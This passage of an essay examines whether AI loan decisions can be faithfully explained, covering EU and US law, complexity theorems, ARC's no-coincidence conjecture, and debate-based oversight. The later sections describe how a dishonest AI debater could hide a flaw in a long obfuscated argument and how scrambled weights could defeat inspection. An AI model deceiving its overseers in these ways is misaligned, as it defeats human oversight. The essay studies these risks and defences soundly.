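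| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing of evidence | probably enough, if the weights are the model's own and the wording is plain | probably enough, if it also covers the model's role | enough, if it names the main facts against the applicant |
| 310 votes out of 500 | not enough | not enough | not enough |
| "With low debt, we would have approved" | perhaps enough, with a list of the data used | doubtful on its own | not enough on its own |

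The tally isn't an acceptable explanation anywhere because it doesn't identify any of the facts behind the refusal. In the United States it is also close to what Regulation B specifically rejects, since 310 votes is just a score that didn't qualify the applicant. The tally would have both problems even if the forest were calibrated.

The contrastive reason is closest to what the CJEU suggested, and in some ways it is the most useful. But it leaves out the missed payment, which is a principal reason under American law. It also leaves out the lender's use of the applicant's income, although the CJEU wants people to understand which of their data went into the decision. The lender could add both facts in two more sentences.

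A weighing of evidence gives the applicant the most grounds to challenge the decision. If the lender counted the overlap between the missed payment and the high debt twice, an applicant who saw the calculation could point out, perhaps with an expert's help, that their true chance of default is below the lender's limit. The contrastive reason would not reveal this mistake, because the reason is accurate for the faulty model.

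But if the lender uses a forest and gets the weights by fitting a second model to the forest's answers, it describes a procedure it didn't apply. That should be a problem under the CJEU's standard, at least where the second model gets the reasons wrong.

None of these laws makes an unfaithful explanation easy to spot. "You missed a payment and your debt is high" looks like an acceptable American refusal notice, whether the lender took those reasons from the model's calculations or a language model wrote them because they are common in refusal letters. The applicant would probably need a regulator or a court to find out where the reasons came from.

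### Can a law define a good explanation?

Skeptics doubt that a legislature can create a legal right to a good explanation, because what makes an explanation good depends on who receives it. *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, supports such a right but takes this worry seriously. It argues that a good explanation identifies the best point to intervene, meaning the change that would have led to the result the person wanted. But people differ in what they can change. Some mortgage applicants could double their down payment with a phone call, while most could never afford it. Someone with severe social anxiety can't just appear more sociable at a job interview, and nobody can get rid of a criminal record.

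The essay accepts that this leaves a lot of work to do, but it separates that problem from the fear that complex algorithms make explanation impossible. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because they forgot to press the clutch, even though this leaves out nearly everything about how the car works. On this view, leaving out details is harmful only when it changes which intervention the explanation suggests. This argument answers the fear about complexity better than it answers the worry about context.

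The CJEU tied the right to an explanation to the purpose of contesting the decision, and left national courts to judge what serves that purpose in each case. This is a better answer to the worry about context, because the right doesn't have to guarantee the most helpful explanation. The European consumer organization BEUC wants the same from Article 86, arguing in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

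This purpose depends much less on what a person can change. Someone who can't erase a criminal record may still be able to show that it belongs to another person with the same name. The rejected applicants at Bostrom and Yudkowsky's hypothetical bank couldn't change where they were born, but knowing that the algorithm relied on their old addresses would have helped their discrimination case.

The skeptics are still right that a flexible standard has a drawback. CK won her first ruling in October 2019, but the CJEU's answer came more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. The American rule is more predictable, but an applicant can get a notice that complies with it and still not know what to do next.

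Lenders could reduce the problem of context by giving applicants several contrastive reasons to choose from. When a model has few features, a program can quickly find the short reasons. The lender doesn't need to guess which reasons are realistic, because the applicant already knows.

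## Whether a convincing and true explanation always exists

A lender whose model uses a few familiar features can nearly always find something short and true to tell a rejected applicant. It is much less clear that this is possible for every model, partly because people who argue about it often have different claims in mind:

- Someone can find a persuasive story for almost any choice.
- Every choice has an exact record of the computation behind it, though the record may be too long to follow.
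- Every good choice has an explanation that is faithful, that a person can follow, and that convinces people because of what made the choice good.

Persuasive explanations are easy to find. "Your debt is high" will satisfy many rejected applicants even if debt played no part in the model's decision, and a programmer could make AlphaGo display a few continuations in which it wins to support its rating of a position.

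Exact records of a model's computation exist too, because a computer reaches each answer in a finite number of steps, but they are too long for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small for 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, so reading the weights alone would take about 14 years. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to write one token, and a person doing one operation per second would need about 440 years to repeat those operations.

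It is unclear whether every good choice has an explanation that is faithful, comprehensible and convincing. The question applies only to good choices, because a faithful explanation of a bad choice should leave people unconvinced. For example, doctors were right to reject a model that treated asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia.

### There are more rules than short texts

One reason to doubt that a convincing and true explanation always exists is the number of possible rules. Ten yes-or-no features can describe 2^10 = 1,024 different applicants. A rule has to approve or refuse each of them, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

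Now suppose an explanation can be at most 500 bits long, or about 70 characters of plain text. There are 2^(k+1) − 1 texts of at most k bits, a formula that *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses to count how many rules can have a short description, so there are 2^501 − 1 texts of at most 500 bits. Even if each described a different rule, fewer than one rule in 10^157 would have a complete description that short.

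A cleverer language doesn't solve this. People could invent a short name for any particular rule, but there are far fewer short names than rules, so nearly all rules would still lack one.

The lender could print all 1,024 answers for ten features on a page or two. With 30 features, there are more than a billion answers, and nearly every rule would take about 50,000 pages to describe.

### What one applicant needs to hear

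The first of two good replies to the counting argument is that learned models are not random rules. A lender uses a model because it does well on new applicants, whereas a rule picked at random would be right about half the time. The four-row tree covers every possible applicant.

The other reply is that an applicant wants to understand one refusal, and may need to know much less than the whole rule to do so. The amount depends on the kind of reason given, as a random rule on ten features illustrates.

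To give a sufficient reason, the lender would nearly always have to list at least seven of the applicant's ten facts. For a given set of six facts to guarantee the refusal, the rule would have to refuse all 16 combinations of the other four features. It already refuses the applicant's own combination, so the chance that it also refuses the other 15 is 1 in 2^15. There are 210 ways to choose six facts out of ten, so the chance that any of these sets guarantees the refusal is at most about 0.6%.

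A contrastive reason would usually be very short. Changing any one of the ten facts has a 50% chance of turning the refusal into an approval, so at least one of these changes works 99.9% of the time. The lender could truthfully write, "If you had owned a car, we would have approved the loan."

So even a random rule can have a short and faithful explanation for almost every refusal. But the applicant would learn nothing about anyone else from it, because owning a car might lead to a refusal for the next person. It also gives no reason to think the decision was right.

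### A thousand features in one sentence

The reply that explaining one choice takes less than explaining the whole rule can also be badly wrong. Suppose a lender checks 1,000 yes-or-no features of each applicant and refuses anyone who has an odd number of them. This is called a parity rule.

Changing any one feature changes the number of features present from odd to even, so the only sufficient reason for a refusal lists all 1,000 features. The usual numerical explanations are no better. If each applicant has each feature with probability 1/2, independently of the others, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.0005. The weight of evidence is zero for the first 999 features, whatever order they are considered in, and infinite for the last. A decision tree would need 2^1000 leaves.

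Yet the whole rule fits in a sentence: "we refuse anyone with an odd number of these features." Someone who hears it can predict every one of the lender's decisions. This explanation of the rule is far shorter than a sufficient reason for any single decision.

The sentence is short only for people who understand odd numbers. Anyone else would need either a lesson in counting first or the full list of cases. The length of an explanation therefore depends on the concepts its audience already has.

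Rao cites a mathematical version of this point, a theorem discovered independently by Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov about the shortest program that computes a given rule. Switching to another programming language changes that program's length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Mathematicians can ignore this amount when the rules are complex enough, but teachers can't, because for a person the equivalent of that translation program may be a year of chess lessons or a degree in chemistry.

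People can learn new concepts, though, as the four grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's. So besides asking whether an explanation is short today, we should ask whether a person could learn the concepts that would make it short, and whether the choice matters enough to be worth the effort.

Even an applicant who understood the sentence about odd numbers perfectly would rightly think the rule a ridiculous way to run a bank.

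### What Rao's theorems prove

Rao tries to state the trade-off between brevity and accuracy as theorems. In Rao's framework, an explanation is a second rule that approximates the model. The explanation's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation counts as interpretable if this length is below some limit.

The central result is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different answer in at least one case. If the two always agreed, the explanation would itself be a shorter program for computing the model, so the model couldn't be more complex than the explanation. The result is nearly true by definition, and it guarantees only one disagreement. With 30 yes-or-no features, an explanation could be wrong about only one of about a billion possible applicants.

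Rao also claims that for nearly every random rule, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong in at least a quarter of cases. That can't be right, because an explanation could list the correct answers for 60% of the cases and, for all the others, give whichever answer is more common among them. It would be wrong in at most 20% of cases but little more than 60% as long as the table.

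Rao's proof works for texts up to about 18% of the table's length. This is still a strong result, since with 30 features it rules out good explanations of up to about 9,000 pages. But the proof applies to random rules, so it doesn't answer the objection that learned models aren't random.

Another result concerns smooth models, whose outputs can't change faster than a certain rate as the features change. To describe one, Rao divides the range of each feature into bands and lists the model's output for every combination. With ten bands each, three features have 1,000 combinations and 15 features have 10^15. Rao attributes the difficulty of explaining models with many features to this growth. But a smooth model may have a much shorter description. Logistic regression on 15 features is smooth, and 16 numbers describe it completely.

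Rao is more optimistic about explaining a model near a single case, arguing that the explanation's length grows only with the logarithm of the neighborhood's size. The proof doesn't count the space needed to store different outputs for different parts of the neighborhood, so it works only where a single output is accurate enough for the whole neighborhood.

Suppose an extra $1,000 of debt changes the chance of default by at most one percentage point. Then "about 40%" is accurate to within five points for anyone whose file differs from the applicant's only by up to $5,000 more or less debt. That is a short and accurate explanation in Rao's sense, but it gives the applicant no reason for the 40%.

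Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error, and suggests that some proposed rules are impossible to satisfy. But an explanation in Rao's sense has to substitute for the whole model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court asked for the procedure that the agency had applied to CK's data. The agency could describe that procedure exactly without enabling CK to work out everyone else's score.

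Program length is also an unreliable guide to what people can follow. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, uses AlphaZero as an example. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines everything about AlphaZero, so AlphaZero is simple by Rao's measure. But someone who read the program would have no idea why AlphaZero prefers one move to another unless they ran the training again.

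### The conflict that Suzuki and Wang prove

Suzuki and Wang argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: the task is complex, the AI system performs well, a person can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, without trying to define interpretability. It is therefore enough to prove that no short explanation exists.

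For an input x and an answer y, their result is

−log Q(y | x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here Q(y | x) is the probability that the system gives answer y, and L is the length of the explanation in bits. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the case. Logarithms are base 2.

The idea behind it comes from data compression. A completely faithful explanation here is one that lets a computer work out the exact probability of every possible answer. With those probabilities, the computer needs about −log Q(y | x) further bits to pick out the answer y, which is fewer bits when the system gave y a higher probability. The explanation and these extra bits together describe y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest description of y.

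Suppose the right answer is a text that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a good system gives it a probability of 2^−100. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must be at least 881 bits long, which is only about 126 characters.

The bound is this weak because a program can always print an answer's text, so no answer is much more complex than its text. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer. The bound may be a serious limit for an image with millions of pixels, but a person who can read a one-page letter can read an explanation of that length.

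For a loan decision, the bound does not constrain the explanation. The answer is a single bit, and "this model refuses this applicant with probability 1" is a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense. It lets a computer work out the probability of each answer, but it only repeats the decision.

Their definition of faithfulness also differs from the one an applicant needs. It is stricter because the explanation has to fix every probability exactly, but looser because it covers only the system's outputs and not what led to them. Two models that always gave the same outputs would have the same completely faithful explanation, even if one used old addresses and the other used debt.

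Suzuki and Wang point out that their result also covers a system's internal values if these count as part of its output. The explanation might then have to contain billions of bits, and it would have to reproduce every internal value, much like the memory printout that Sheh and Monteath described.

They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a system's behavior that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. This advice is sensible, but the theorem supports it less than they suggest. They leave to future work the limits on partly faithful explanations, which would be more relevant to people.

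### Accurate but incomplete

In a 2019 paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued more broadly that advanced AI systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. No one could take in a full account of a decision that depends on billions of weights, and any simplification leaves something out.

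Both points are true, but an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate, like the driver's remark about the clutch. "With low debt, we would have approved" can be completely true of a network with a billion weights. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows only if "completely accurate" means "complete".

A more radical possibility is that some choices have causes but no reasons. A network's weights produce its answer the way the shape of a riverbed makes water flow to the left. Nobody expects a justification for the water's direction, and perhaps it is a mistake to expect a rational account of the network's choice.

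The random rule on ten features fits this description, because its refusals have no explanation beyond the table of answers. But it would predict which new borrowers default no better than chance. If a network predicts defaults well year after year, it would be strange if there were no reason for its success.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed as a general principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, because there is no obvious reason why the share shouldn't be 10%.

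The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, posted in February 2025, turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits. Each circuit takes a string of 3n bits and outputs a string of the same length. The circuits are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The outrageous coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

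Take n = 10, so that the strings have 30 bits. There are 2^20, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all the strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, 1,024 of them will do so. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10^445. In general, the chance is

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

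Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones, so no output can end in zeros as well. This takes one sentence to explain. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has an explanation that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit along with a text about it, such that:

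- For every circuit with the property, some text makes the program accept. The length of this text grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99% of random circuits, no text makes the program accept.

The text only has to point out some structure that could produce the property, not prove that the circuit has it, and the program may sometimes accept a circuit without the property. If 99% became 100%, the conjecture would amount to the computer science claim that NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most experts think this claim is false, and so does ARC.

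ARC first considered using circuits that output 1 for every input as the coincidence to be explained. But many kinds of random circuit do this, so it isn't surprising. A program could also check it fairly well without an explanation, by trying a few inputs.

### Where the conjecture stands

ARC came up with the conjecture in 2023. According to a note at the top of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for a while by the time of the post, although its wider research partly depends on the conjecture being true. In March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. This helps people trying to prove the conjecture, who would get the stronger versions too if the assumption holds, as well as people trying to disprove it, because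 disproving a stronger version would disprove either the original or the assumption.

In a forum discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. It also reported that, in its experiments with small reversible circuits, those that had the property had very obvious structure that produced it. This is encouraging, but the conjecture is about what happens as circuits grow, and these circuits may be too small to contain more obscure structure.

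One commenter thought the general principle was almost certainly wrong, because some patterns in mathematics hold for a huge number of cases before they fail, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC replied that a reason needn't be a proof. The commenter then appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, according to which some facts have no explanation shorter than running the calculation.

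ARC answered that only surprising facts need a reason. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 calculations. If each has a 1% chance of some odd result, about ten should have it by chance, which needs no explanation, but if far more do, there should be a reason.

Similarly, when a lender's model refuses thousands of applicants, a few refusals will look odd by chance, and they may have no cause that anyone would call a reason. But the model's success on new borrowers is too regular to be chance. So the principle supports explanations of why a model works more than it supports explanations of each choice it makes.

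### Reasons that nobody can read

Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to follow the explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, because the explanation is meant for a program to read.

Such an explanation could still be useful. Suppose a system causes a disaster only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of disaster is then 10^−18, so it would take about 10^18 test runs to see one. A program given the three conditions could estimate the chance from about 3 million runs. A person can follow this explanation too, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be far too complex for a person to understand.

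A reason may also be long because the world is complicated. One participant in the forum discussion asked whether a network's success would count as explained if the network had learned a compressed table of facts. ARC replied that its explanations would have to contain such regularities, for example that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". An explanation of a language model would then include a huge number of them, and a person might understand each one but could never read them all. A lender's forest could likewise be accurate because of thousands of small facts about borrowers, each too minor to mention to an applicant.

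Even when a reason exists, it may be impossible to find in the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast method could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that standard methods of looking inside a network would be hopeless if someone had scrambled its weights this way. ARC hopes to get around this by recording a network's structure as it forms during training.

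According to the same account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a model and using it, and continued failure would be a serious warning sign. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is only about whether the explanations exist, but a lender can't give an applicant an explanation that nobody knows how to find.

### Experts and a layperson

A system may have good reasons for a choice and still be unable to convince the person who has to decide whether to accept it. The researcher Paul Christiano asks whether there is always a gap between the conclusions a system can reach and those it can convincingly justify to someone else. His question comes from *Human arguments and AI control*, an Arbital essay about judging an AI system's actions by its explanations for them.

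Christiano assumes that developers have trained the system to be as compelling as possible rather than honest. People would then have to tell good actions from bad ones using explanations that are all designed to persuade. For this to work, the explanations would have to teach any unfamiliar concepts they use and cover the alternatives and the evidence against the conclusion.

It is hard to test this on AI systems that know less than their users, so Christiano proposes testing it on people. In his experiment, experts advise a layperson on a difficult question in the experts' field. The experts don't care about the layperson or the truth. The layperson has little time but controls what the experts get rewarded for. The experiment tests whether the layperson can set up the rewards so as to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared.

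In Christiano's simplest example, one expert makes a recommendation, a second argues against it, and the layperson rewards whichever expert is more persuasive. This could work well for the lender that counted overlapping evidence twice. The first expert would argue for refusing the loan, and the second would point out the double counting. The layperson would need to understand only that mistake, not the whole model.

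Christiano suggests running such tests for two to eight hours and comparing the layperson's answers with those the experts would have given. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because human experts may be too polite to exploit every weakness in their audience, or simply bad at deception. AI systems may also think in ways much less familiar to us than human experts do, which Christiano considers a bigger problem than their greater capability. And a system might be good at reaching conclusions but unable to explain them, however carefully people listened.

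### Flaws that nobody can find

The second expert in this example wins by pointing to one mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which this strategy fails. A dishonest debater gives an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the flaw, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong.

For example, fast tests can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number in general. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime, divide all its possible factors into a million ranges, and assert that each range contains none. The opponent knows from the test that at least one of these assertions is false but can't say which.

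Here the opponent could win by explaining the test to the judge. But in many fields an expert may reject a conclusion because of judgment built up over years, which is as hard to justify to a layperson as the argument for that conclusion.

The judge can't distrust all long arguments, because some of them are right. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is about 37%. An opponent could reasonably say that the argument probably contains a mistake, but could say the same about every argument of this length, including the sound ones. If there is exactly one mistake, checking 20 steps at random would find it only 2% of the time.

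A good choice may not have a convincing explanation, even if a sound argument for it exists and a person can follow any one step of that argument. If an unsound argument can look exactly the same to that person, the sound one shouldn't convince them.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover can then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that step.

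This removes the advantage of a hidden flaw. If the prover's argument is so confusing that even the prover can't tell which step is wrong, the prover also can't tell which of the estimator's probabilities to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one.

The main assumption is that true claims have stable arguments, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. The argument with 1,000 steps isn't stable. If the chance of a mistake in each step is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the chance that every step is right falls from 37% to 14%. An argument with several independent lines of support would be more stable, because its conclusion could still hold if one of them failed. Nobody has shown that every true conclusion has an argument like this.

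The proof is also about idealized debaters and judges, so it doesn't show how well people would do. And a debate can establish at most that a decision was right, not how the model reached it. For example, two debaters might convince a judge that a loan applicant's chance of default is above 30%, even though the model that refused the loan looked only at the applicant's old addresses.
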